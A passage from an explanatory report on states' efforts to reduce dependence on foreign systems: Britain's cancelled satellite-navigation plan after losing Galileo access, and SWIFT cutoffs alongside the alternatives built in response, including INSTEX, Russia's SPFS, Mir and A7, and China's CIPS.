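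Britain lost access partly because of its own decision to leave the EU, and under rules it had helped to write as a member. Still, the loss is well documented, much more so than the stories about Kargil or the Chinese missiles. The government responded quickly, starting work on a British satellite navigation system in May 2018 and later setting aside £92 million to study it. It expected the complete system to cost up to about £5 billion.

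In September 2020 the government ended the programme and replaced it with one that would look for other ways to provide position and time from space. Britain had the industry to build navigation satellites, but the cost was high for what the new system would have added. As American allies, British forces already had the encrypted GPS signal, and anyone in Britain could keep using the public signals of GPS and Galileo. Britain had seen no need for the PRS in the early 2000s for much the same reason. A third constellation using similar frequencies would also have given little protection against jamming, which was a more likely danger than the United States denying Britain access to GPS.

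Prestige and jobs helped keep Galileo alive after its business case collapsed. They were not enough in Britain, where one government would have had to pay for the whole system and could cancel the plan before signing large contracts.

### Money, components and other people's satellites

| | GLONASS | NavIC | British plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Collapsed in the 1990s, doubled after 2000 | $210 million approved in 2006, rising to $527.9 million by 2014 | Up to about £5 billion, never committed |
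| Components | Russian rockets and clocks, much imported electronics | Indian rockets, imported clocks, some Indian clocks since 2023 | Strong satellite industry, no rocket of its own |
| Other systems | GPS for civilians, but unsafe to rely on in a war with NATO | GPS, Galileo and GLONASS, also used by the armed forces | Public GPS and Galileo, and encrypted GPS for the armed forces |
| Result by December 2026 | Global service | Regional service with the minimum of four satellites | Cancelled in 2020 |

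Money explains much of the difference between Russia in the 1990s and Russia a decade later, but it does not explain why Britain, the richest of the three countries per person, was the one to give up. The other systems available to each country explain more. Suppose that a government puts the chance of losing GPS at 5 per cent. If GPS is all it has, a £5 billion replacement is worth buying when the loss would cost more than

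£5 billion / 0.05 = £100 billion

Now suppose that it can also use Galileo, with the same 5 per cent chance of losing it, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the loss would have to exceed

£5 billion / 0.0025 = £2,000 billion

The probabilities are invented, but they show how much a second foreign system can reduce the value of a national one. The result depends heavily on the assumption that each foreign provider would decide independently whether to deny its signals. In a war between Russia and NATO, the United States and Europe would probably deny theirs together, so Galileo is of little use to Moscow as a backup. India can use American, European and Russian satellites, whose owners are unlikely to act together against it. This makes gaps in NavIC easier to tolerate, and perhaps leaves the government in less of a hurry to fill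 them. Britain would have had to lose the trust of both Washington and Brussels before it lost both GPS and Galileo.

### The cases that leave no satellites behind

A researcher who studied only completed systems would miss Britain, and so would overestimate how often dependence leads to a lasting alternative. A list of completed systems can show how many of their builders feared a cutoff, but not how likely a state with that fear is to build its own system.

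The two answers can differ widely. Suppose 20 states fear losing a foreign service and three of them build a lasting replacement, while 40 states have no such fear and one of them builds a system anyway. Fearful states then make up 75 per cent of the builders, but only 15 per cent of fearful states built a system, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. In this example fear makes a system six times as likely, but most fearful states still end up without one.

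Adding cancelled plans corrects only part of the error, because many dependent states never plan a system. Pakistan accepted access to China's military signal instead of building its own satellites. France and the European Space Agency decided against a European system before the EU changed course. Most governments simply use GPS. These governments are hard to study because a decision not to build rarely produces a budget or a public announcement, and it is often unclear whether a government was content with GPS or too poor to replace it.

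The date of the study also matters, because a count of only the systems in good working order would include the same programme in some years and leave it out in others. GLONASS was a success in 1996, close to a failure in 2001 and a success again in 2011. NavIC had seven satellites providing positions in early 2019 and three in July 2026.

Completed systems also attract better origin stories, because journalists and officials have a reason to explain BeiDou and NavIC, and a wartime refusal is more memorable than years of budget meetings. The disputed incidents near Taiwan and at Kargil are therefore famous, while Britain's exclusion from Galileo, which certainly happened, is less well known because Britain never built its own system. In all these cases, fear of dependence did more to start programmes than to finish them. Finishing took years of funding, parts that the builder could make or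 keep buying, and a belief that other countries' satellites would not be good enough.

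## The exclusion of Iran and Russia from SWIFT, and Russia's SPFS and Mir

SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and 2018 and began disconnecting Russian banks in 2022. These cutoffs certainly happened, whereas the GPS incidents near Taiwan and at Kargil are disputed. Russia had been building replacements for SWIFT and the Western card networks since 2014, so Russia's case shows what a state gains by starting years before a cutoff.

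### How EU law reached a Belgian cooperative

In July 2010 the EU froze the assets of a list of Iranian banks and companies because of Iran's nuclear programme. The freeze stopped European banks from dealing with a listed Iranian bank, but SWIFT could still carry that bank's messages to the rest of the world. EU ministers closed this gap on 15 March 2012. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibits anyone from supplying "specialised financial messaging services" to those on the list, though it does not name SWIFT.

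A decision of this kind commits the EU's governments. SWIFT traces its own obligation to Regulation 267/2012, from the same month, which as an EU regulation binds companies directly. According to SWIFT (2012), the Belgian Treasury confirmed that the ban covered companies such as SWIFT. On 17 March, two days after the ministers' decision, SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported that SWIFT's chief executive, Lazaro Campos, called this "extraordinary and unprecedented".

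In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The EU took many of the banks off its sanctions list in January 2016, and SWIFT reconnected them almost four years after cutting them off.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. The EU stayed in the agreement, so EU law did not require SWIFT to exclude the Iranian banks again, but SWIFT suspended some of them anyway in November 2018. SWIFT calls the suspension regrettable and says it acted to protect the stability and integrity of the global financial system. It does not mention American sanctions, but they are the most likely reason, because banks own SWIFT and few large banks would risk losing access to the dollar. The suspension is hard to reconcile with SWIFT's statement that it cannot choose which jurisdiction's sanctions to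 follow. It also showed that Iran's agreement with the EU did not guarantee Iranian banks access to SWIFT, even though SWIFT is subject to EU law.

### INSTEX, a way to trade without sending money

Britain, France and Germany wanted to save the nuclear agreement, and to do that they had to keep some trade with Iran going. On 31 January 2019 they announced INSTEX, a company that would let European and Iranian firms trade without sending money between Europe and Iran. It would begin with medicine, medical devices and food, and later open to companies from other countries, according to European Sanctions' *E3 launch INSTEX to facilitate European trade with Iran* (2019).

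INSTEX was meant to offset debts. Suppose a Finnish company sells medicine worth €1 million to an importer in Tehran, and an Iranian farm sells pistachios worth €1 million to an importer in Hamburg. Normally, each importer would pay the seller abroad. Under INSTEX, the Hamburg importer would instead pay the Finnish company in euros, and STFI, a partner institution in Iran, would have the Tehran importer pay the farm in rials. Both sellers would be paid without any money crossing a border or passing through a bank in New York.

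This works only up to the value of the smaller trade flow. If Europe sold Iran €800 million of goods and bought €200 million, for example, INSTEX could offset only €200 million and would need another source of money to pay European sellers the remaining €600 million.

Oil purchases could have supplied the missing euros, but Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, when the United States cancelled the waivers that had allowed it. Without oil, Europe sold Iran far more than it bought. European governments never worked out how to cover the shortfall, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*.

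INSTEX completed one transaction in its four years, a sale of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000 in March 2020. Its owners, by then ten European states, voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the three founding governments blamed Iran, which they said had blocked every later proposal for political reasons. The statement also describes the closure as a purely commercial decision.

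A Bourse & Bazaar article by a co-author of an early proposal for such a company blames mostly the Europeans. They invested little, and many officials in finance ministries and central banks did not want to help blunt American sanctions. INSTEX's first managing director left over concerns about his association with it. The two accounts are compatible. Iran did obstruct INSTEX, but it had less reason to cooperate with a company that could not handle oil and had taken more than a year to complete one small sale. Even with full Iranian cooperation, the shortage of euros would have kept the volume low.

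Several of the same governments had spent billions on Galileo. The United States did not punish anyone for receiving Galileo's signal, but a European company that traded with Iran risked losing its business in America, no matter who arranged the payment.

### Two Russian projects begun in 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on cards from several Russian banks. In September the European Parliament called on the EU to consider excluding Russia from SWIFT. The EU did not do so for another eight years, but Russia's central bank, the Bank of Russia, started preparing at once.

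That year it set up NSPK, a company to process card payments inside Russia, and began testing the messaging system SPFS. NSPK launched its own card, Mir, in 2015. SPFS came into full operation in 2017, according to *Russian SWIFT counterpart already has 150 non-residents from 16 countries*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. That took three years, compared with 17 for Galileo. A messaging system needs software, encryption and telephone lines, all of which Russia already had.

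The motive for SPFS is better documented than the motive for any of the satellite systems, because Russia and the United States agree on it. According to TASS, Elvira Nabiullina, governor of the Bank of Russia, told parliament in April 2022 that the bank had developed SPFS when the threat of losing SWIFT first appeared in 2014. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, also dates SPFS to 2014 and says that Russia's express purpose was to weaken the effect of sanctions. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Builds Alternative to SWIFT as Part of Digital Sovereignty Push* places SPFS among Russia's wider efforts to replace Western technology, including work on a separate Russian internet.

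Russia had a small part in overseeing SWIFT at the time. The central banks that supervise SWIFT had created a forum in 2012 to share information with other central banks, including those of Russia, China and India. Russia still built SPFS, but the forum had no say over sanctions, so it could not protect Russia from them.

### How a bank uses SPFS

A Bank of Russia (2024) presentation for prospective users explains how a foreign bank can connect directly to SPFS. The bank first sends the Bank of Russia an application and translated copies of its registration documents. After signing an agreement, it collects Russian encryption software called Signatura, gets the Bank of Russia to certify its keys, and arranges a secure line from the Russian companies Rostelecom or TransTeleCom.

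To send a payment instruction, the bank's computer can put a file in a folder. SPFS software signs and encrypts the file and sends it over the secure line to the Bank of Russia's system. The recipient's software decrypts it and checks the signature. Because the file can follow SWIFT's formats, a bank does not have to rewrite its payment software. The bank pays 1 ruble per message, or 0.8 rubles if it sends at least 500 a day, both less than 2 US cents. A bank can also connect through a service bureau, an existing user that forwards messages for its clients and sets its own prices.

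Joining SPFS makes a foreign bank depend on Russia, which certifies the keys and controls the lines. This is a minor risk for a bank that also has SWIFT, because it could go back to SWIFT for any partner still connected to it.

As the Bank of Russia acknowledges, the banks still need correspondent relations with each other. Suppose a Russian company owes 10 million tenge to a supplier in Kazakhstan. Its bank can send the instruction through SPFS, but the Kazakh bank can carry it out only if the Russian bank has tenge in an account there, or if a third bank will transfer the money for both. If the Kazakh bank has closed the account for fear of American sanctions, the supplier is not paid even though the message arrives. If the debt is in dollars, American sanctions can also stop the payment in New York.

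### The bans from 2022, and payments inside Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU amended its 2014 sanctions (Regulation 833/2014) in March and June 2022 to prohibit providing messaging services to listed Russian banks. SWIFT disconnected those banks and their listed Russian subsidiaries, as well as listed banks in Belarus. The EU listed more Russian banks in 2025.

In July 2025 the EU also turned the messaging ban into a ban on all transactions with the listed banks. A bank that has lost only SWIFT can still send instructions to a European correspondent by SPFS, email or telephone, but a transaction ban prohibits any European correspondent from acting on them.

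The EU never excluded every Russian bank. Some banks, including units of foreign institutions, still had SWIFT in September 2022, according to the news site Rappler. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which is hardly a neutral source, has published figures for Russia's SWIFT traffic. Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia without SWIFT* (2025) gives them as 70 million messages in 2022, 24 million in 2023, 18 million in 2024 and 8 million in the first half of 2025. The service says that traffic fell by 55.5 per cent in 2022, so the total for 2021 must have been about

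70 million / (1 − 0.555) = 157 million

Russian banks were still using SWIFT a good deal, since 8 million messages in six months is about 44,000 a day, so Komersant Ukrainian exaggerates when it calls the result complete isolation. The damage to foreign trade was also smaller than the fall in messages suggests, because the fall includes messages that Russian banks used to send each other, which the intelligence service says have almost disappeared.

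Russian banks moved those messages to SPFS. In March 2023 the Bank of Russia told banks to use only domestic services for transactions inside the country, according to the Jamestown Foundation. By April 2024 more than 98 per cent of financial messages within Russia went through SPFS, Nabiullina said, as reported in TASS's *Almost 100% of financial transactions inside Russia go through domestic SWIFT equivalent*.

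By the start of 2022, SPFS had been in full operation for more than four years and had about 390 users. Yet Russian banks were still sending well over 100 million messages a year through SWIFT. A bank had little reason to switch while SWIFT worked and its foreign partners used it. Most domestic traffic moved to SPFS only after a cutoff from SWIFT and an order from the central bank. Because Russia had started early, SPFS was already working by then.

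### Mir after Visa and Mastercard left

Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, but Russians could still pay by card within Russia. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request to a central computer, called a switch, which passes it to the customer's bank and returns the answer. The card company normally runs the switch, but Russian law required domestic payments to go through NSPK's switch, whatever brand was on the card.

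Visa and Mastercard cards from Russian banks therefore kept working in Russian shops after both companies left. BTW Media explains that these cards stopped working abroad and that foreign cards stopped working in Russia. Six months later, only a third of Russian bank cards were Mir cards. Without NSPK's switch, most of the other two-thirds would probably have stopped working at home too, so the switch may have protected ordinary Russians more in 2022 than the Mir card did.

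Mir's share has since grown, reaching half of Russians' card transactions by early 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The Bank of Russia's *National Payment System* reports 493.9 million Mir cards issued by April 2026, more than three for each inhabitant, so many are probably spares or out of use. Government policy contributed to this growth, since pensioners, civil servants and people on benefits all receive Mir cards.

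Russians can also pay through SBP, an instant transfer system that the Bank of Russia launched in 2019. SBP and other alternatives to cards accounted for 14.1 per cent of cashless payments by value in the last quarter of 2025. According to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia expects to complete assessment of NPCS' market value* (2026), the Bank of Russia is now confident enough in NSPK to plan to privatise part of it in 2027 while keeping control.

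Mir has done much worse abroad. In September 2022 the United States sanctioned Vladimir Komlev, the head of NSPK, but not the card system itself. Banks in Turkey, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Uzbekistan, all countries that Russia counted as friendly, still stopped accepting Mir. NSPK then stopped publishing the list of countries where the card worked. By April 2024 it was fully accepted abroad only in Venezuela, Cuba, Belarus and two breakaway regions of Georgia, though some banks in Vietnam and the former Soviet republics also took it.

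### Why few foreign banks joined SPFS

The Bank of Russia and its officials are the source of all the figures for SPFS membership:

| Date | All users | Foreign users | Countries | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | not given | 52 | 12 | Nabiullina, to parliament |
| September 2022 | 440 | over 100 | withheld | Alla Bakina, head of payment systems |
| Late 2023 | 550 | 150 | 16 | Olga Skorobogatova, first deputy chair |
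| End of 2023 | 556 | 159 | 20 | Bank of Russia |
| End of 2024 | 584 | 177 | 24 | Bakina and the Bank of Russia |
| End of 2025 | 579 | not given | not given | Bank of Russia, draft policy paper |
| June 2026 | 573 | not given | not given | Bank of Russia, draft policy paper |

Foreign membership grew quickly after the cutoff. In September 2022 Bakina said that more participants had joined in the first half of that year than in all previous years. This can only be true of foreign users, since about 390 of the 440 participants were already members. Growth then slowed, and Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025) reports that only 18 foreign institutions joined in 2024. SPFS has 177 foreign users, while SWIFT has more than 11,000 member institutions.

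Outsiders can't check who these users are. The Bank of Russia took the list off its website in April 2022 and now shows it only to members, presumably to protect them from sanctions. The foreign users could include large banks, or they could be mostly small banks and branches of Russian banks. The figures also don't show how many messages cross a border.

The latest figures, from Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026), show that SPFS membership has fallen to 573 organisations and that the system carried 11 per cent fewer messages in 2025 than in 2024. The Bank of Russia attributes the drop in messages to several large banks, which temporarily switched to exchanging them through its payment system in early 2025. Traffic had risen by 23 per cent in 2024, according to TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial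 Messaging System*, so the total for 2025 was still about 9 per cent above that for 2023.

Western governments have tried to keep foreign banks out of SPFS. In June 2024 the EU prohibited its banks outside Russia from using the system. On 21 November the US agency OFAC warned in *Sanctions Risk for Foreign Financial Institutions that Join Russian Financial Messaging System* (2024) that it may impose sanctions on any foreign financial institution that has joined SPFS, and that it regards joining after the warning as a red flag. It also advises banks to be careful in dealing with members, so a bank could lose partners by joining even if OFAC never acted against it.

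Most banks have an easy choice, because joining SPFS would put far more income at risk than it would bring in. For example, a bank might earn $50 million a year from business that needs dollars and expect another $1 million a year from joining. Joining would be a bad bet if it raised the bank's yearly risk of losing the dollar business by more than 2 percentage points. A bank that has already lost access to dollars has much less to fear. OFAC notes that sanctioned Iranian banks have joined SPFS, and Iran says it has connected its own messaging system, SEPAM, to the Russian one. The warning therefore tends to leave SPFS with the foreign members least able to help Russia reach the rest of the world.

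Total membership has fallen by 11 since the end of 2024. The decline fits the timing of the American warning, but it is small, and some of the departures may be Russian banks that closed or merged. The warning probably did more to discourage new members than to drive out existing ones.

### Rubles, yuan and A7

Russia has had more success in changing the currency of its trade. In 2025 Russian exporters received 54.4 per cent of their payments in rubles and 30.6 per cent in the currencies of countries that Russia calls friendly, above all China's yuan. The shares for imports were similar, according to the Bank of Russia's summary of the year's results, *Итоги работы Банка России за 2025 год* (2026). In February 2026 the ruble's share of all foreign trade payments reached 60 per cent, while the combined share of the dollar, the euro and other "unfriendly" currencies fell to 13.1 per cent, according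 to TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February* (2026).

Paying in rubles or yuan avoids American banks, which a new messaging system cannot do. Yuan payments can also go through China's clearing system, CIPS. But payments in either currency still need a foreign bank that will deal with a Russian one, and a foreign seller that accepts rubles has to spend them in Russia or find someone who wants them. The currency figures count completed payments but don't show what companies paid intermediaries, how long they waited, or which deals they gave up.

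Companies that can't find a willing bank use cryptocurrencies, cash, offsetting of debts and accounts abroad, according to Ukraine's intelligence service. The Russian bank PSB combined several of these methods in A7, a payment platform it set up in 2024. A7 makes payments by transfer or with promissory notes in dollars, euros, yuan, UAE dirhams or Turkish lira. It also uses a stablecoin called A7A5, a digital token meant to keep the value of one ruble.

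National Capital's *A7 Plans to Become a Global Alternative to the SWIFT System* (2026), an enthusiastic article by a Russian economist, describes how the A7A5 token works. A company in Kyrgyzstan issues it, backed by ruble deposits at PSB. A Russian importer buys A7A5 with rubles and moves it over a public network such as Ethereum, with no bank in between. The importer can exchange it for USDT, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar, and sell the USDT for the currency the supplier wants.

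That route still depends on the dollar. USDT's issuer can freeze tokens, so a user who avoids American banks may still depend on a private company that has reasons to cooperate with American authorities. Petr Fradkov, the head of PSB, said that almost the whole stablecoin market relied on the dollar, according to Sputnik 日本 (2026), the Japanese edition of a Russian state news outlet. He said that A7 also keeps pools of money in different countries, so it can complete a deal without a conventional cross-border payment. This resembles INSTEX's method and has the same weakness if Russian companies need to pay more in one country than they receive there.

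In August 2026, Fradkov said A7 had about 15,000 corporate customers and handled up to 2,000 payments a day. One of A7's executives says it is more efficient than the Russian part of SWIFT was in 2021. It may be faster or more reliable, but it is much smaller. If the Ukrainian figures are right, Russian users sent about 430,000 SWIFT messages a day in 2021, more than two hundred times A7's daily payments. Many of those messages were domestic, and one payment can need several, but neither fact comes close to accounting for the gap. A7A5's turnover had passed $100 billion by early 2026, but that includes every transfer of the same token, so it doesn't measure the value of goods bought and sold.

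According to Sputnik's *Russia Showcases Payment Systems Operating Beyond Western Control* (2026), the Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin told President Putin in October 2026 that Russian banks and their foreign partners were already processing payments without Western systems. Many of them are, but roughly one-eighth of Russia's trade is still paid for in the currencies of countries Russia calls "unfriendly", which suggests that Russian companies have not found substitutes for all Western systems.

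### What eight years of preparation bought

Iranian banks had two days between the EU's decision and their disconnection in 2012. Russia had eight years between the first threats and the main cutoff, and used them to ensure that shops, banks and government offices inside the country could keep paying each other. The Bank of Russia could do this alone because it regulates every Russian bank, could require them all to join, and issues the rubles in which they settle. Message fees are low, but they exclude much of the cost, which BTW Media says Russian banks bear through new software, staff and compliance work. Preparing was still almost certainly worth it, because nearly nine-tenths of Russian retail spending is cashless.

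More time would probably not have brought many more foreign banks into SPFS. Before 2022 they could reach nearly every Russian bank through SWIFT, so a second system offered them little. Afterwards they had a reason to join, but they feared American sanctions that could cut off their access to dollars. Russia had the technical ability to build the system but could not offer foreign banks enough to outweigh that risk.

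The threats of 2014 also reduced some of the power Western governments later had over Russia. Cutting off a few banks' cards did limited damage, but it showed the Russian government that every card in the country was vulnerable. If Visa and Mastercard had left that year, Russia would have had no national switch to keep their cards working. The Russian government kept building SPFS despite continued access to SWIFT, but that access kept Russian banks using SWIFT for most of another decade, so losing it still hurt their foreign business.

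## China's CIPS

China's Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) moves money as well as messages, unlike Russia's SPFS, and does so almost entirely in yuan. Banks with CIPS accounts can pay each other without using a SWIFT message or a bank in New York. China started the project in 2012 and launched the system in October 2015, although its banks had access to SWIFT throughout.

### How yuan change hands

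Before CIPS, foreign banks made yuan payments through Bank of China's branches in Hong Kong and Macao, or through other banks acting as their agents. A central bank official said staff had to process much of this by hand (Wang, 2012, *New RMB system in the works*).

Direct participants in CIPS have accounts in the system, while indirect participants have only an identifying code and pay through a direct participant. Under the People's Bank of China's *Rules for Business Conducted through the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System* (2018), each account starts and ends the day at zero and can't be overdrawn, so a bank has to put money in before it can pay anyone. The money comes from China's domestic system for large payments, and whatever remains at the end of the day goes back there. The 2018 rules also required a foreign direct participant to fund its account through a mainland bank, called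 a custodian.

Suppose an importer in Bangkok owes 5 million yuan to a factory in Shenzhen, and both companies' banks are direct participants in CIPS. In the morning, the Thai bank's custodian puts 20 million yuan into the bank's CIPS account. The Thai bank takes the 5 million from the importer and sends CIPS an instruction. CIPS checks the balance, reduces it to 15 million, adds 5 million to the Shenzhen bank's account and forwards the instruction. Nobody can then revoke the payment, and the Shenzhen bank credits the factory. If the Thai bank's balance had been too low, the instruction would have waited in a queue. Banks can also submit payments in batches, which CIPS offsets against each other at set times.

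Now suppose the importer is in Nairobi and its bank is an indirect participant, which keeps a yuan deposit with a direct participant in Johannesburg. The Nairobi bank sends the Johannesburg bank a payment request outside CIPS, normally over SWIFT. The Johannesburg bank then deducts 5 million yuan from the deposit and pays the Shenzhen bank through CIPS, as before. If the factory's bank were also an indirect participant, the payment would need another message outside CIPS at the Chinese end.

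Even direct participants have often sent their payment instructions over SWIFT. In March 2016 the company that runs CIPS agreed to use SWIFT as its channel to SWIFT's users worldwide (SWIFT, 2016). A bank that lost access to SWIFT could therefore keep making payments through CIPS only if it was a direct participant with its own line to the system, or had another secure way to reach a direct participant.

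### Why China built it

Fear of losing SWIFT was probably not China's main reason for building CIPS, although the timing of the announcement suggests a response to sanctions. A newspaper run by the People's Bank of China, the central bank, reported the decision to build the system on 30 March 2012, 13 days after SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks. But the central bank had already studied the technical feasibility with commercial banks, which probably took longer than 13 days. *System to promote yuan use globally* (Wang, Diao and Chen, 2012) reported that officials at a briefing on 11 April said the system would probably use SWIFT for its messages, which would have been an odd choice if they mainly feared losing access to it.

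Commercial reasons alone were enough to justify building CIPS. Companies were already using yuan for nearly 10 per cent of China's trade, but these payments cost more than payments in dollars. The new system would operate for 17 or 18 hours a day instead of eight or nine, so that banks in other time zones could use it during their working day. Officials expected to finish it in one or two years, but it took three and a half. The first direct participants included Citibank, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank (Campbell, 2023, *The Cross-Border Interbank Payment System*). China is unlikely to have started with these banks if it had designed CIPS mainly to evade Western sanctions.

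Security did play some part. Campbell cites a 2010 paper by the Chinese academic Hu Bo, who recommended a dedicated payment system and listed American access to SWIFT's records among the risks of the existing arrangements. Chinese officials also wanted to monitor payments more closely themselves. A source told China Daily (March 2015) that CIPS would help the central bank control risk by monitoring payment information. According to the Government of Canada's *Beijing creates its own global financial architecture*, regulators had caught branches of Chinese banks using internal channels to bring yuan back into China for illicit purposes.

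In *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System*, García Herrero (2026) gives sanctions more weight, writing that Chinese policymakers closely studied those imposed on Russia in 2014. These came two years after the project began, so they cannot explain the decision to start it, but they may explain why China persisted. In August 2015, two months before CIPS launched, China unexpectedly devalued the yuan. Money poured out of the country, the government tightened capital controls, and the yuan's international use stalled for several years. China still launched an expanded second version of CIPS in 2018. By then it may have wanted the system for security, or it may have expected the yuan to recover.

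Chinese writers now discuss the security motive openly. *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization* (Greene, 2026) cites an outlet affiliated with China's foreign ministry, which argued in 2026 that paying for energy in yuan would protect China if it lost access to the dollar system in "extreme cases". Most likely, China built CIPS mainly to spread the use of its currency and came to value it more as protection after seeing what happened to Russia.

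García Herrero calls Russia's disconnection in March 2022 the turning point for CIPS. But the value of payments grew by only 23.4 per cent year on year in the first half of 2022, compared with more than 40 per cent in 2024. Interest rates may explain some of the later growth. American rates rose as high as 5.5 per cent while China was cutting its own, which made the yuan one of the cheapest currencies in Asia to borrow.

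### Trillions of yuan and millions of messages

*MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS* (Zhou, 2026) gives figures from the system's launch to 2025, and Campbell gives the value for 2021. For 2026, iFeng's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026) reports a Bloomberg calculation, and an Economic Daily article republished by Xinhua gives the number of participants at the end of August.

| Period | Value of payments (yuan) | Direct participants | Indirect participants |
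|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2015 | not given | 19 | 176 |
| 2021 | about 80 trillion | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 175 trillion | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 180.2 trillion | 193 (year end) | 1,573 (year end) |
| January to October 2026 | 182.8 trillion | 211 (August) | 1,642 (August) |

Growth slowed to about 3 per cent in 2025, but the monthly average for the first ten months of 2026 was about 22 per cent higher than in 2025.

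It is tempting to compare these values with SWIFT's traffic, but they measure different things. In March 2026 CIPS handled about 36,000 payments a day, worth 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion), according to FXC Intelligence (2026). The average payment was therefore

920.5 billion / 36,000 = 25.6 million yuan, or about $3.7 million

SWIFT carries over 50 million messages a day, according to *International use of the yuan proceeds slowly* (2025), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. That is roughly 1,400 messages for every CIPS payment, but SWIFT doesn't necessarily handle 1,400 times as much business, because one payment can need several messages and many SWIFT messages concern securities or account statements. Some also carry the instructions for CIPS payments, so the same payment can appear in both systems' figures. Message counts also don't measure the amounts paid.

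The value of CIPS payments also does not show how much trade has moved to the yuan. In 2024, yuan payments for China's trade in goods came to 12.4 trillion yuan, according to the People's Bank of China's 2025 report on the currency. Even if CIPS had handled all of them, they would have made up only 7 per cent of the 175 trillion yuan it processed that year. Much of the rest is financial. Goldman Sachs estimates that bond investment accounts for 46 per cent of cross-border yuan transactions, according to iFeng.

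It is fairer to compare CIPS with other systems that settle payments. CHIPS, the New York network that large banks use for dollars, settled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to Greene. That is about 15 times the CIPS daily average for March 2026, a record month. CIPS isn't the largest system for yuan either. RMB CHATS, a Hong Kong system that settles yuan payments outside the mainland, handled more than three times as much as CIPS in 2025.

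### How much CIPS still relies on SWIFT

The yuan's share of SWIFT payments by value fell from 4.7 per cent in mid-2024 (BOFIT) to 2.47 per cent in October 2025 (SWIFT, *RMB Tracker*, 2025). In *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, Steil and Schuster attribute the fall to payments becoming harder to see rather than to declining use of the yuan.

Steil and Schuster estimate that about 80 per cent of CIPS payments in 2022 came with SWIFT messages. Only direct participants can send CIPS's own messages, and their number has risen from 139 in 2024 to 193. Steil and Schuster infer that banks now send through CIPS many instructions that would once have gone through SWIFT. If the share of CIPS payments with SWIFT messages fell from 80 to 50 per cent, SWIFT would lose three-eighths of its messages for those payments even if yuan use did not fall.

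The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Steil and Schuster give no source for the 80 per cent and no later figure to compare with it. A bank can also become a direct participant and still use SWIFT for most of its messages. They present the growth in the value CIPS handles alongside the fall in SWIFT's figures, but that growth is weaker evidence than it seems. CIPS settles a payment whichever network carries the instruction, so moving a message from SWIFT to CIPS adds nothing to that value.

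Some of the fall on SWIFT may also reflect lower use of the yuan abroad. Payments through RMB CHATS were worth about 24 per cent less in March to June 2026 than in the same months of 2024, according to Greene.

More direct support comes from Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank. In October 2026 he said that the yuan made up 6 to 7 per cent of global payments if one included CIPS and banks' internal networks, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in SWIFT's data, as reported by Ding (2026), in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*. Adding payments to the count can only increase the world total, so SWIFT's data would cover at most

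4 / 6 = 67 per cent

of yuan payments, and probably less. Pan has an interest in a high figure, and some of the missing payments stay inside a single bank and never reach CIPS. But if he is roughly right, SWIFT's data now miss a large part of the yuan's use.

Other researchers think CIPS and SWIFT will continue to complement each other. Campbell argues that they can't really compete while CIPS specialises in China's own currencies and SWIFT carries messages about all currencies. In mid-2025 BOFIT reported estimates that most CIPS messages still went through SWIFT, but also cited a report that the share was falling. FXC Intelligence wrote in 2026 that CIPS still relied on SWIFT for a large proportion of its transactions. Fair Observer's *China's Use of Renminbi and CIPS Challenges US Dollar but Falls Short* (2026), a reply to Steil and Schuster, argues that CIPS remains too weak to challenge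 the dollar.

These views can be reconciled, because CIPS can become much less dependent on SWIFT without taking much of its business when so little of the world's trade is in yuan. Less dependence matters more to China than taking business, since it would let Chinese banks keep paying their main foreign partners in yuan after a cutoff from SWIFT. It also already leaves Western governments with less information about those payments.

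### The rules of February 2026

China's central bank announced new rules for CIPS on 26 December 2025, and they took effect on 1 February 2026. The bank said the old rules no longer met the needs of a growing system, according to the Hangzhou government's *China revises rules for cross-border RMB payment system* (2026).

Kumar (2026) reports in *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip* that the rules open CIPS to currencies other than the yuan. They support payment-versus-payment, in which both halves of a currency exchange go through at the same time, so neither side can pay and receive nothing. The change was limited, because the 2018 rules already provided for such exchanges between the yuan and foreign currencies, and CIPS has handled Hong Kong dollars since September 2021, according to Campbell. He also notes that going further would be risky for China, because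 any country whose currency CIPS handled could threaten it with sanctions.

The new rule on custodians may matter more. A foreign direct participant no longer needs a mainland bank to fund its account, and can appoint any qualified direct participant to do this instead. The Thai bank in the earlier example could use a bank in Singapore. Ju Jiandong, a professor at Tsinghua University, told Zhou that this would make it much easier for foreign banks to join. CIPS gained 17 direct participants between the end of March and the end of August, after gaining only one in the first quarter. That fits Ju's prediction, though some of these banks may have planned to join anyway.

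### The war in Iran

The average daily value of CIPS payments rose by nearly 50 per cent between February and March 2026, after the United States attacked Iran. Payments reached a record 1.22 trillion yuan on one day in April. Some analysts linked the surge to oil sales in yuan and to the yuan tolls that Iran was reportedly charging ships to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

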